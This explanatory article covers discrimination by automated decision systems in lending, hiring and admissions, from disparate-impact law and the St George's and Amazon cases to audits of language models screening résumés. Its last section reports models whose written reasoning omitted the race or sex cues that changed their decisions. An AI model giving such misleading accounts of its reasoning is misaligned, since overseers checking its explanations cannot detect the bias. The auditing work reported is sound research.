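# Discrimination by automated decision systems in hiring, lending and sentencing

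## How a system that learns to separate outcomes comes to separate groups

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or guide decisions about people. Employers use them to rank job applicants, lenders to approve or refuse credit, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Most use records of past cases to derive a rule for telling good outcomes from bad ones, then apply that rule to predict outcomes for new people. In the broad sense, such a system discriminates when it systematically disadvantages a protected group. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. A system can discriminate in this sense even if nobody intends it to and the data don't include the trait.

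*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) gave an influential account of how this happens in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) put the same account into plainer words for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Barocas and Selbst were not asking employers to give up data mining. A formal rule leaves less room for an interviewer's prejudices, and statistical predictions often beat expert judgement. The *Introduction* to Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning cites a 2002 study in which automated underwriting of loans was both more accurate and less racially disparate. But the same procedure can also produce the opposite result.

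### From old files to a decision

A lender that wants to automate its approvals starts with the vague aim of lending to good risks. A computer cannot work with that, so someone has to choose a target variable, which is the outcome the system will predict. It must be defined precisely enough to look up in the lender's records, such as whether the borrower repaid in full within two years. The lender then records the outcome of each old loan, and this is the loan's label. The lender also chooses the features, which are the facts about a borrower that the system may use, such as income, existing debts or length of credit history.

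The computer then fits a score. With a single feature, such as the length of a credit history, it can do this by counting. The share of past borrowers with long histories who repaid becomes the predicted chance of repayment for the next applicant with a long history. With fifty features, hardly any two borrowers are alike on all of them, so the fitting procedure gives each feature a weight and adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. Any feature that improves this agreement can receive weight, regardless of why it is associated with repayment.

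The last step is to set the threshold, the score at which the decision changes from refuse to approve. The threshold does not come from the data. A lender that will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of default sets it at 90%, and a lender that charges higher interest might accept 80%. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision.

### One feature and two groups

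Suppose the lender predicts repayment from one feature, length of credit history, and approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 90%. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, people with long histories repay 95% of the time and people with short histories 80% of the time, so the lender approves everyone with a long history and refuses everyone else. The groups differ only in how many people have long histories, 800 in A and 400 in B.

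| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long histories (95% repay) | 800 | 400 |
| Short histories (80% repay) | 200 | 600 |
| Selection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Applicants who would repay | 920 | 860 |
| Good payers whom the lender refuses | 160 (17%) | 480 (56%) |
| Repayment among approved applicants | 95% | 95% |

Applicants from B get loans at half the rate of applicants from A, and the lender's mistakes are even more unevenly distributed. The lender turns away 17% of the people in A who would have repaid and 56% of those in B, because the good payers this rule misjudges are those with short histories, and B has three times as many of them.

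A lender that tested its score for bias in the most obvious way would find nothing. Of the people it approves, 95% repay in either group; of the people it refuses, 80% would have repaid in either group. Group membership is not among the features, and adding it would change no decision, because once the lender knows the length of someone's history the group adds no information. (That a score can be equally reliable for two groups and still make unequal errors is the core of the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score in US criminal courts.)

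The size of the gap depends a good deal on the threshold. Overall, 92% of applicants in A and 86% in B would repay, a difference of six percentage points. The rule produces a forty-point difference in approval rates because it approves everyone who meets the threshold and rejects everyone else. If the lender lowered the threshold to 80%, it would approve all 2,000 applicants and the gap would disappear, but 11% of its loans would go bad instead of 5%.

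A single round of lending also understates the effect over time. People in B with short histories do not get the loans that could lengthen those histories, and the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. For this reason, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe machine learning as a loop in which people measure the world, fit a model to the measurements and act on its predictions, and their actions change the world they measure next.

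### Where the disadvantage gets in

In the example, every label is correct, every group is well represented, and the feature means the same thing for everyone. Real systems seldom meet all three conditions. Barocas and Selbst examine each step in building a system for ways it could disadvantage a group.

People choose the target before any computer is involved. Lenders could choose "repaid in full", "never paid late" or "earned the lender a profit", and each would rank the same applicants differently. Employers have a wider choice, since a "good" employee may be one who stays for years, sells the most or gets high marks from a manager. Barocas and Selbst stress that some of these definitions can affect protected groups more than others, and reasonable people will disagree about which is right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider mistakes in choosing the target especially serious, because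 a system that predicts the wrong thing will be flawed however accurate its predictions are. They also note that creditworthiness is an idea lenders invented because they needed it in order to lend, rather than a property people have in the way they have a height.

The clearest measured case comes from health care. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the sickest patients but had the system predict cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores for the same level of illness. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients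 enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers changed the target and trained a new version to predict illness, the number of chronic conditions it missed in Black patients fell from nearly 50,000 to 8,000, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

Even with a sensible target, the labels may be wrong for one group. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list 8% of B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because a branch that serves B loses payments. If credit history is the only feature, these errors don't change who is approved. The recorded repayment rate for long histories, across both groups, drops from 95% to 92.5%, which is still above the threshold.

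Then someone adds postcode to the data. A and B live in different postcodes, so the computer can now fit a separate repayment rate for each group. Among applicants with long histories, the recorded rate is 95% in A's postcodes and 87.4% in B's. B's true rate is also 95%, but the records wrongly count 8% of its repayers as defaulters. Because 87.4% is below the lender's 90% cutoff, the lender refuses everyone in B, including 380 of the 400 applicants with long histories who would have repaid.

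This case is troubling because the postcode looks like an improvement to the lender. If the lender checks the new score against its files, the predictions fit better than before, since the files contain the same errors. Barocas and Selbst make the general point that without unbiased data for comparison, standard tests will show good performance. In one of their hiring examples, an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, and a system that learns from those rejections will mark such graduates down. In another, managers have given disabled workers worse reviews for equal work, and the system will learn from those reviews as if they were accurate. A footnote adds a harder case, in which members of a group may really perform worse because their workplace is hostile to them. The labels are then accurate, so correcting the records would not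 help.

Records can also mislead when they contain too few people from one group. Suppose the lender starts noting whether applicants have paid their rent on time for years, and that half of those with short credit histories in each group have done so. Among people with short histories in A, 80% repay whether or not they have a good rent record. In B, where more people have managed without banks, 95% of those with good rent records repay, against 65% of those without. If the files hold 1,000 past borrowers from each group, they include 400 people with a short history and a good rent record, of whom 365 (91%) repaid, and the lender begins to approve such applicants. If the files hold 1,000 borrowers from A and only 100 from B, they include 130 such people, mostly from A, of whom 83% repaid, and the lender goes on refusing them. Barocas and Selbst worry about this pattern in employment, where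 an employer's few successful older workers may have different credentials from the many younger ones. An employer will have few records of any group it has rejected in the past or has not bothered to recruit from.

No amount of data helps if the lender does not ask about rent. It cannot distinguish the 300 people in B with short histories and good rent records from the 300 with short histories who are much riskier, so it refuses all 600. The features are too coarse for these applicants, but they work well enough for A, where most people have long histories. If the lender did collect rent records from a balanced sample, B's selection rate would rise from 40% to 70% and A's from 80% to 90%, while repayment among approved applicants would fall only from 95% to 94%.

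Employers do something similar when they rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. That reputation may reveal little about skill, and members of some protected groups attend highly regarded universities at lower rates. More data can help here. Barocas and Selbst report that companies that searched new public sources for overlooked talent ended up with more diverse workforces. But better information costs money, whereas the university's name is free, and Barocas and Selbst leave open whether the expense justifies less accurate assessments of people about whom less is known.

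All these routes involve some mistake or shortage, but proxies can put a group at a disadvantage without either. A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership. Credit history is one in the original example, because two-thirds of the long histories belong to A and three-quarters of the short ones to B. It also predicts repayment, correctly and equally well in both groups. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. That distance can be closely tied to race because American cities are segregated. Evolv therefore dropped it, though other companies kept it.

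Dropping a proxy can have odd results. Without credit history, the lender could only assign everyone the average repayment rate of 89%, and it would refuse all 2,000 people. Dropping postcode from the version with faulty labels, however, would restore loans to 400 applicants in B who deserve them. The two features may predict group membership equally well, but credit history tracks actual repayment, while postcode tracks only an error in the files. A lender cannot tell this difference from how strongly each feature correlates with group membership. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must follow group membership before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use anyway. In *Discrimination by Database*, a review of their essay, Grimmelmann (2014) considered the limits of race-neutral rules a familiar subject that algorithms made new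 and urgent.

Finally, someone may do any of this on purpose. A lender that wanted to keep B out could choose a postcode, target or set of examples that it knew would disadvantage B, then present the score as the neutral basis for its refusals. Fears about big data have tended to centre on this practice, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. They give it less weight than the unintentional routes because plaintiffs already find it hard to prove intent, so a prejudiced employer gains little from a complex and costly disguise. Intent is still hard to prove, but the argument about cost is probably weaker now because the tools are much cheaper than they were in 2015.

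### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law goes sector by sector. The two statutes that matter most for hiring and credit, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set them out in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which binds employers and covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which binds lenders and also covers age, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. Two legal concepts run through this field. (European law draws a comparable line between direct and indirect discrimination.)

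Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Barocas, in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, divides it into formal and intentional treatment. A lender that used race as a feature would be engaging in formal disparate treatment, even if race improved the predictions and no one acted out of ill will. Masking is intentional disparate treatment. The other routes can involve neither kind, in which case a plaintiff has to claim disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

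The concept of disparate impact goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). At its power station in Draper, North Carolina, Duke Power had confined Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. It dropped that policy in 1965 but required a high school diploma for work outside Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted such work. Neither requirement mentioned race, but in 1960 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a battery of tests that included these two, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

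The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate when Duke Power adopted its diploma and test requirements, and the Supreme Court did not dispute that. It noted that the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But the Court still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are ["fair in form, but discriminatory in operation"](), unless the employer can show a business necessity for them. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to the work. White employees it had hired without diplomas before the rule were doing the jobs well and winning promotions.

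An impact claim under Title VII now has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative is another rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap in selection rates. The first two steps come from *Griggs*, and the statute now contains the third as well.

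The same steps apply to the lender. Using credit history alone, it approves 80% of applicants in A and 40% in B. It has a reasonable justification, since applicants with long histories have higher repayment rates. The plaintiff's best chance is to propose an alternative. Rent records look like a good one, because using them would allow many more approvals in B while lowering the repayment rate by about one percentage point. The lender would answer that rent records cost money to collect and check.

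With postcode and faulty labels, the gap is far worse, 80% against 0%, but the plaintiff may have a harder time because the lender's records support using postcode. According to those records, dropping it would appear to lower repayment among approved applicants from 95% to 92.5%. Only someone who discovered that B's payments had been misrecorded could show that dropping postcode would not lower actual repayment.

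Barocas and Selbst doubted that disparate impact law would catch much of the discrimination they described. Duke Power lost its case because it had no evidence that its tests predicted anything, and data mining is designed to produce such evidence. Under the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures, an employer can defend a test by showing that it correlates significantly with important parts of the job. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" data mining in most cases. They divide the problem models into those that are "too good", because they accurately pick up real inequalities through proxies, and those that are "not good enough", because the data are faulty. The law can do little about an accurate model once a court accepts that what it predicts matters to the job. A faulty model can be challenged in theory, since the employer could repair it, but someone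 must first find the fault. Many employers also buy the software from outside and cannot repair it themselves, which makes it hard to argue that they refused to. A stricter reading of "necessity" would catch these models, but Barocas and Selbst estimated that it would also nearly end the use of data mining in hiring.

Since then the federal government has moved in the other direction. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, gave up disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency said that claims without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. The second reason has some merit, because a company cannot find gaps between groups without counting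 people by group, and one that fears a lawsuit may be tempted to adjust the numbers directly. But it does not apply to every remedy. The lender that adds rent records approves applicants from every group on the same terms, and *Griggs* itself rejected preference for any group, minority or majority.

The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October 2026 to undo the change, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a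 press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit. In employment, the disparate-impact test is written into Title VII, which an agency cannot repeal, and job applicants can still sue under it themselves.

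## Amazon's résumé tool and a London medical school: learning from past choices

A lender's old files at least record whether each borrower repaid. Employers and universities have no comparable record for most applicants, so they may be tempted to use earlier selectors' choices as the labels. A good applicant then means one those selectors would have picked. A London medical school did this in the 1970s, with a program simple enough that investigators could later find the bias in its rules. Amazon seems to have done something similar with machine learning from 2014, but outsiders know much less about how its system worked.

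### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's rejected three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first reading of the forms mattered a great deal. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and wrote a program to do the same, hoping to save time and make the process more consistent. In 1979 both the program and the human assessors screened the school's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

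The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant with a non-European name could lose 15 points, and women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) pointed out in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that these deductions had nothing to do with academic record. Franglen had adjusted the program until it matched the panel, which had already been marking these applicants down.

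Some staff, concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, reviewed the program and noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, learned of the review and in December 1986 went to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission's report of 25 February 1988 found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. The school accepted this and revised its procedures, as a minister told Parliament four days later (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school.

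Lowry and Macpherson reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* gives the number as up to 60 "non-Caucasian" candidates in one year, which would leave out any women who lost interviews because of their sex. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, they would have received about 42 offers. The school tried to contact people it might have wronged and offered places to three.

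St George's had not seemed likely to be discriminating, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But such percentages mean little without the corresponding share of applicants, which nobody was collecting. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. It also said that staff who use a program to select people are responsible for finding out what it contains. Many staff at St George's did not know what their program contained, and those who did had failed to report its bias.

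Other schools were probably discriminating in similar ways without a program. A later analysis of 28 British medical schools, reported by The Independent, found that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to get into 12 of them. IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had written its prejudices into code, which gave the commission concrete evidence.

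### What agreement with the panel measures

The 1979 trial convinced the school's administrators that the program could replace human selectors. A simplified version shows what they could and could not learn from the trial. Suppose the human panel interviews 500 of 2,000 applicants, and its penalties for sex and name deprive 60 people of interviews, which go to 60 others. Here is how three programs would compare with that panel.

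| Program | Agreement with the panel | Interviews lost to the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 75% | Not applicable |
| Copies every judgement except the penalties | 94% | 0 |
| Copies every judgement, including the penalties | 100% | 60 |

Of the two serious programs, the fair one scores lower. It selects for interview the 60 people the panel turned away and leaves out the 60 who took their places, and the test counts all 120 decisions as errors. Anyone who keeps adjusting a program to match this panel's decisions more closely will end up adding the penalties to it.

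Real programs never match perfectly, which makes the agreement rate even less informative. At 90 to 95% agreement, the program and the panel would differ on 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants. A program that had dropped the panel's penalties could differ by that much, and so could one that had added penalties of its own. Lowry and Macpherson took the figure to mean that the program had reproduced the panel's bias and added none of its own. They were probably right, given how Franglen built it, but the agreement rate alone could not have shown this.

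Developers usually test a score on past cases they didn't use to fit it. That test fails here, as with the lender's misrecorded payments, because those cases also contain the panel's penalties. Checking each group separately doesn't help either, because a score that copies the panel perfectly agrees with it about every woman and every man. Selection rates would differ between groups, but the school could attribute that to differences in the applicants.

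To find the fault, someone needs evidence from outside the panel's decisions. They could read the rules or submit the same form under two different names. They could also check how well applicants later did as medical students, but not for those St George's rejected, because it never taught them.

### Amazon's résumé ranker

Amazon's project began in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the work. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

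By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was treating men and women differently for software development and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. That explains the penalty well if the tool scored résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones. But a shortage of women in the data would not produce the penalty in every kind of system. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, and Amazon had hired 10% of each. A system trained to tell hired applicants from rejected ones would have had no basis for marking down "women's",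 because the word would not have predicted rejection. For such a system to learn the penalty, the records must have shown a lower hiring rate for applicants with that word on their résumés.

Dastin does not say what the labels were. Amazon has never published the labels, the models, the size of the penalty, the names of the colleges or the number of women who were ranked lower as a result.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models could still do so because deleting a word does not change the labels. If the old decisions went against women, a model retrained without "women's" will still match those decisions better by giving weight to anything else that distinguishes women's résumés from men's. If the team merely set the weight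 on "women's" to zero, the other weights would have stayed as they were, including any on proxies for sex.

One source told Dastin that the technology favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Anyone checking the list of terms would notice "women's", but few people would object to "executed". Small weights on many of the 50,000 terms can add up to a large difference. Removing every term that one sex uses more often would also remove much of the information about applicants' work.

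The project had problems besides bias, and bias may not have been the main reason it failed. The tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Dastin's sources said that the models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. A system fitted to tell past applicants apart would be expected to do this, because a skill that nearly all of them list does not distinguish them, even if the job depends on it. By early 2017 executives had lost hope and Amazon had disbanded the team.

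Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems but said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Nobody outside the company can say whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

Amazon continued to automate hiring. It says that for some roles it now uses machine learning to move applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter, who still reviews everyone else. It also says that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses this process. By April 2026, Amazon was also selling Connect Talent, software that interviews applicants and writes notes for recruiters, CGTN (2026) reported.

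### Trying candidates whom recruiters overlook

One way to avoid copying recruiters' choices is to predict the outcomes of those choices. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried this with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of the interviews they granted led to no hire. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applications but under 5% of hires.

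Li and colleagues also built a model of the recruiters' own choices, much as Franglen had. Given one applicant whom recruiters had interviewed and one whom they had not, it ranked the first higher 77% of the time. But among the people interviewed, those it scored higher were no more likely to be hired, and if anything slightly less. A second model, fitted to predict which interviewees the company would hire, ranked a hired interviewee above one who was not hired 64% of the time. A developer who compared only these two percentages would have chosen the wrong model, because the second was better at identifying people the company would hire. The company had hired 17% of the interviewees whom only the hiring model scored in the top half, compared with 7% of those whom only the recruiter model scored in the top half.

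However, changing the target did not help Black and Hispanic applicants. Given the same number of interviews as the recruiters, the hiring model reduced these applicants' share from 9.4% to 4.2%. Its data included few successful Black and Hispanic candidates, and it always chose the applicants who looked best based on the data so far.

The third model was designed to select some applicants about whom it had little evidence. Its score was the predicted chance of being hired plus a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12%, give or take 3 points, and another has 10%, give or take 8. The ordinary model ranks the first higher. The third model adds the margin to each prediction, giving 15% and 18%, and ranks the second higher. After every 100 applicants, it added the available outcomes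 to its data. If a type of candidate does badly, the prediction falls and the bonus shrinks, so the model stops selecting them.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model that predicts hires | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring model used race and sex as features, which could amount to disparate treatment in the United States. Without those features, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate dropped only slightly. Li and colleagues also tried the ordinary hiring model with a quota matching the applicant pool, but only about 10% of its choices would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' rate.

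The hiring rates for the models are less certain than the shares of each group. Li and colleagues worked from old records, so they had to use the results of similar people who got interviews to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data missed. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the strict recruiters' choices did no better than the lenient ones', which suggests that recruiters noticed little beyond what was in the data. As a more direct check, Li and colleagues looked at borderline applicants who got interviews only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

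Exploration also cannot correct biased labels. Hiring managers decided who counted as a success at this company, and Li and colleagues had performance or promotion records for only a couple of hundred hires. If an exploring program at St George's had learned from the panel's grades, it would have put forward more applicants with non-European names, the panel would have marked them down, and those low grades would have strengthened the program's tendency to reject such applicants.

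## Language models that screen résumés

Amazon had to build its ranker from its own files. An employer doesn't need such files if it uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. The employer describes the job, pastes in a résumé and asks whether to interview the applicant. But it has no labels of its own to inspect, and nobody can read the model's rules the way staff at St George's could read Franglen's. Researchers therefore test the models from outside, using a method that economists had already tried on human employers.

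### The paired-résumé test

A researcher writes two applications with equivalent schooling and experience, randomly assigns a name common among white Americans to one and a name common among Black Americans to the other, and sends both to the same employer. An employer might call back only one applicant for many reasons, but over thousands of applications, only the names can explain a consistent difference in callbacks.

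In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago with résumés that had white-sounding or Black-sounding names. They sent two applications with each kind of name to each of 1,112 openings, according to *Audits as Evidence* (2019). *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) quotes callback rates of 9.65% for white names and 6.45% for Black names. An applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

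For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) explains that they counted any attempt to reach the applicant within 30 days as a contact. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Some later work gives 1.6 points, the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. Men and women were contacted at about the same rate on average, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

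Names are an imperfect signal of race. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), another large test of employers, used "Black" surnames, and between 54% and 90% of people with those surnames identify as Black. Adding one of them to a Black first name raised the share of readers who thought the name was Black from 75% to 82.5%. Employers who miss the signal treat both applications alike, so the test understates how strongly employers who notice it react. If a quarter of employers missed it and the rest cut callbacks for applicants with Black names by four percentage points, the measured gap would be three points.

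### One-word answers from fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this method to fourteen language models. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. They showed the model one applicant at a time, along with the employer, job title, location and date of the advert, but no job description. They told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

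If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the name has made no difference. Only the discordant pairs, in which one applicant gets a yes and the other a no, contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced 1,396 discordant pairs, or 5.8% of all pairs. The applicant with the white name got the yes in 953 of them, and the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is the difference between these counts divided by the total number of pairs, (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

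McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this by treating each discordant pair as a coin toss. In 1,396 fair tosses, each side would come up about 698 times, and the count would seldom differ from that by more than 40. Four pairs share each advert, so the pairs aren't quite independent, but after allowing for that, Gao and colleagues still put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points. They ran the same test for sex on 48,048 pairs.

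In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white names or men. Brackets mark gaps that Gao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest, and the approval rates come from the race test.

| Model | Applicants approved | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
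| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
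| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, by about as much as the human employers in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, though the gaps for Gemini and Grok are not significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations and suspect that it came from the training companies use to make models behave acceptably. The study provides fairly broad evidence that later models do not favour white names, but it included only one earlier model and did not test their explanation.

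Percentage points can also mislead about the size of a gap. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 3.2 points meant that Black names got two-thirds as many callbacks as white ones. GPT-3.5-turbo approved nearly everyone, so a gap of 2.12 points left Black names with about 98% as many. Claude 3 Haiku's gap between the sexes was far larger in relative terms. It approved roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.79. (The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often.)

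GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap on average. When it approved only one applicant in a pair, it chose the one with the white name 1,382 times and the one with the Black name 1,421 times. Yet it approved so few people that nearly half of its approvals went to someone whose counterpart in the pair it rejected. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, and Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how often this happens. The model also approved 45% of applicants in the test for sex but 13% in the test for race, although the question was the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which suggests that something besides the names changed between the two runs.

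### Audits with other results

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Wilson and Caliskan found a strong preference for white names in embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A program can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. The applicant's name is part of the résumé's text, so it also affects the numbers.

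The University of Washington reports that two of its researchers tested three such models and found that white names came out ahead 85% of the time, women's names came out ahead 11% of the time, and Black men's names never came out ahead of white men's. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that cutting the résumés down to a name and a job title raised the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. This is presumably because the name then made up more of the text.

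A 2025 audit by An and colleagues also found lower scores for Black men, but higher ones for Black women, across more than 360,000 résumés, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). Such effects can cancel out. If a model adds two points for Black women and subtracts two for Black men, an audit with equal numbers of each will show no overall racial gap. Gao and colleagues' tables give race and sex separately, so they could not reveal this pattern.

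In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) suspected that such tests were too simple. Earlier researchers had found that telling the model not to consider race or sex could nearly eliminate the gaps. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, one model's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Across models and settings, the gaps reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates or women. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

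Three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasons never mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no acknowledgement of this in the model's reasoning. An employer checking these explanations for discrimination would find no sign of it.

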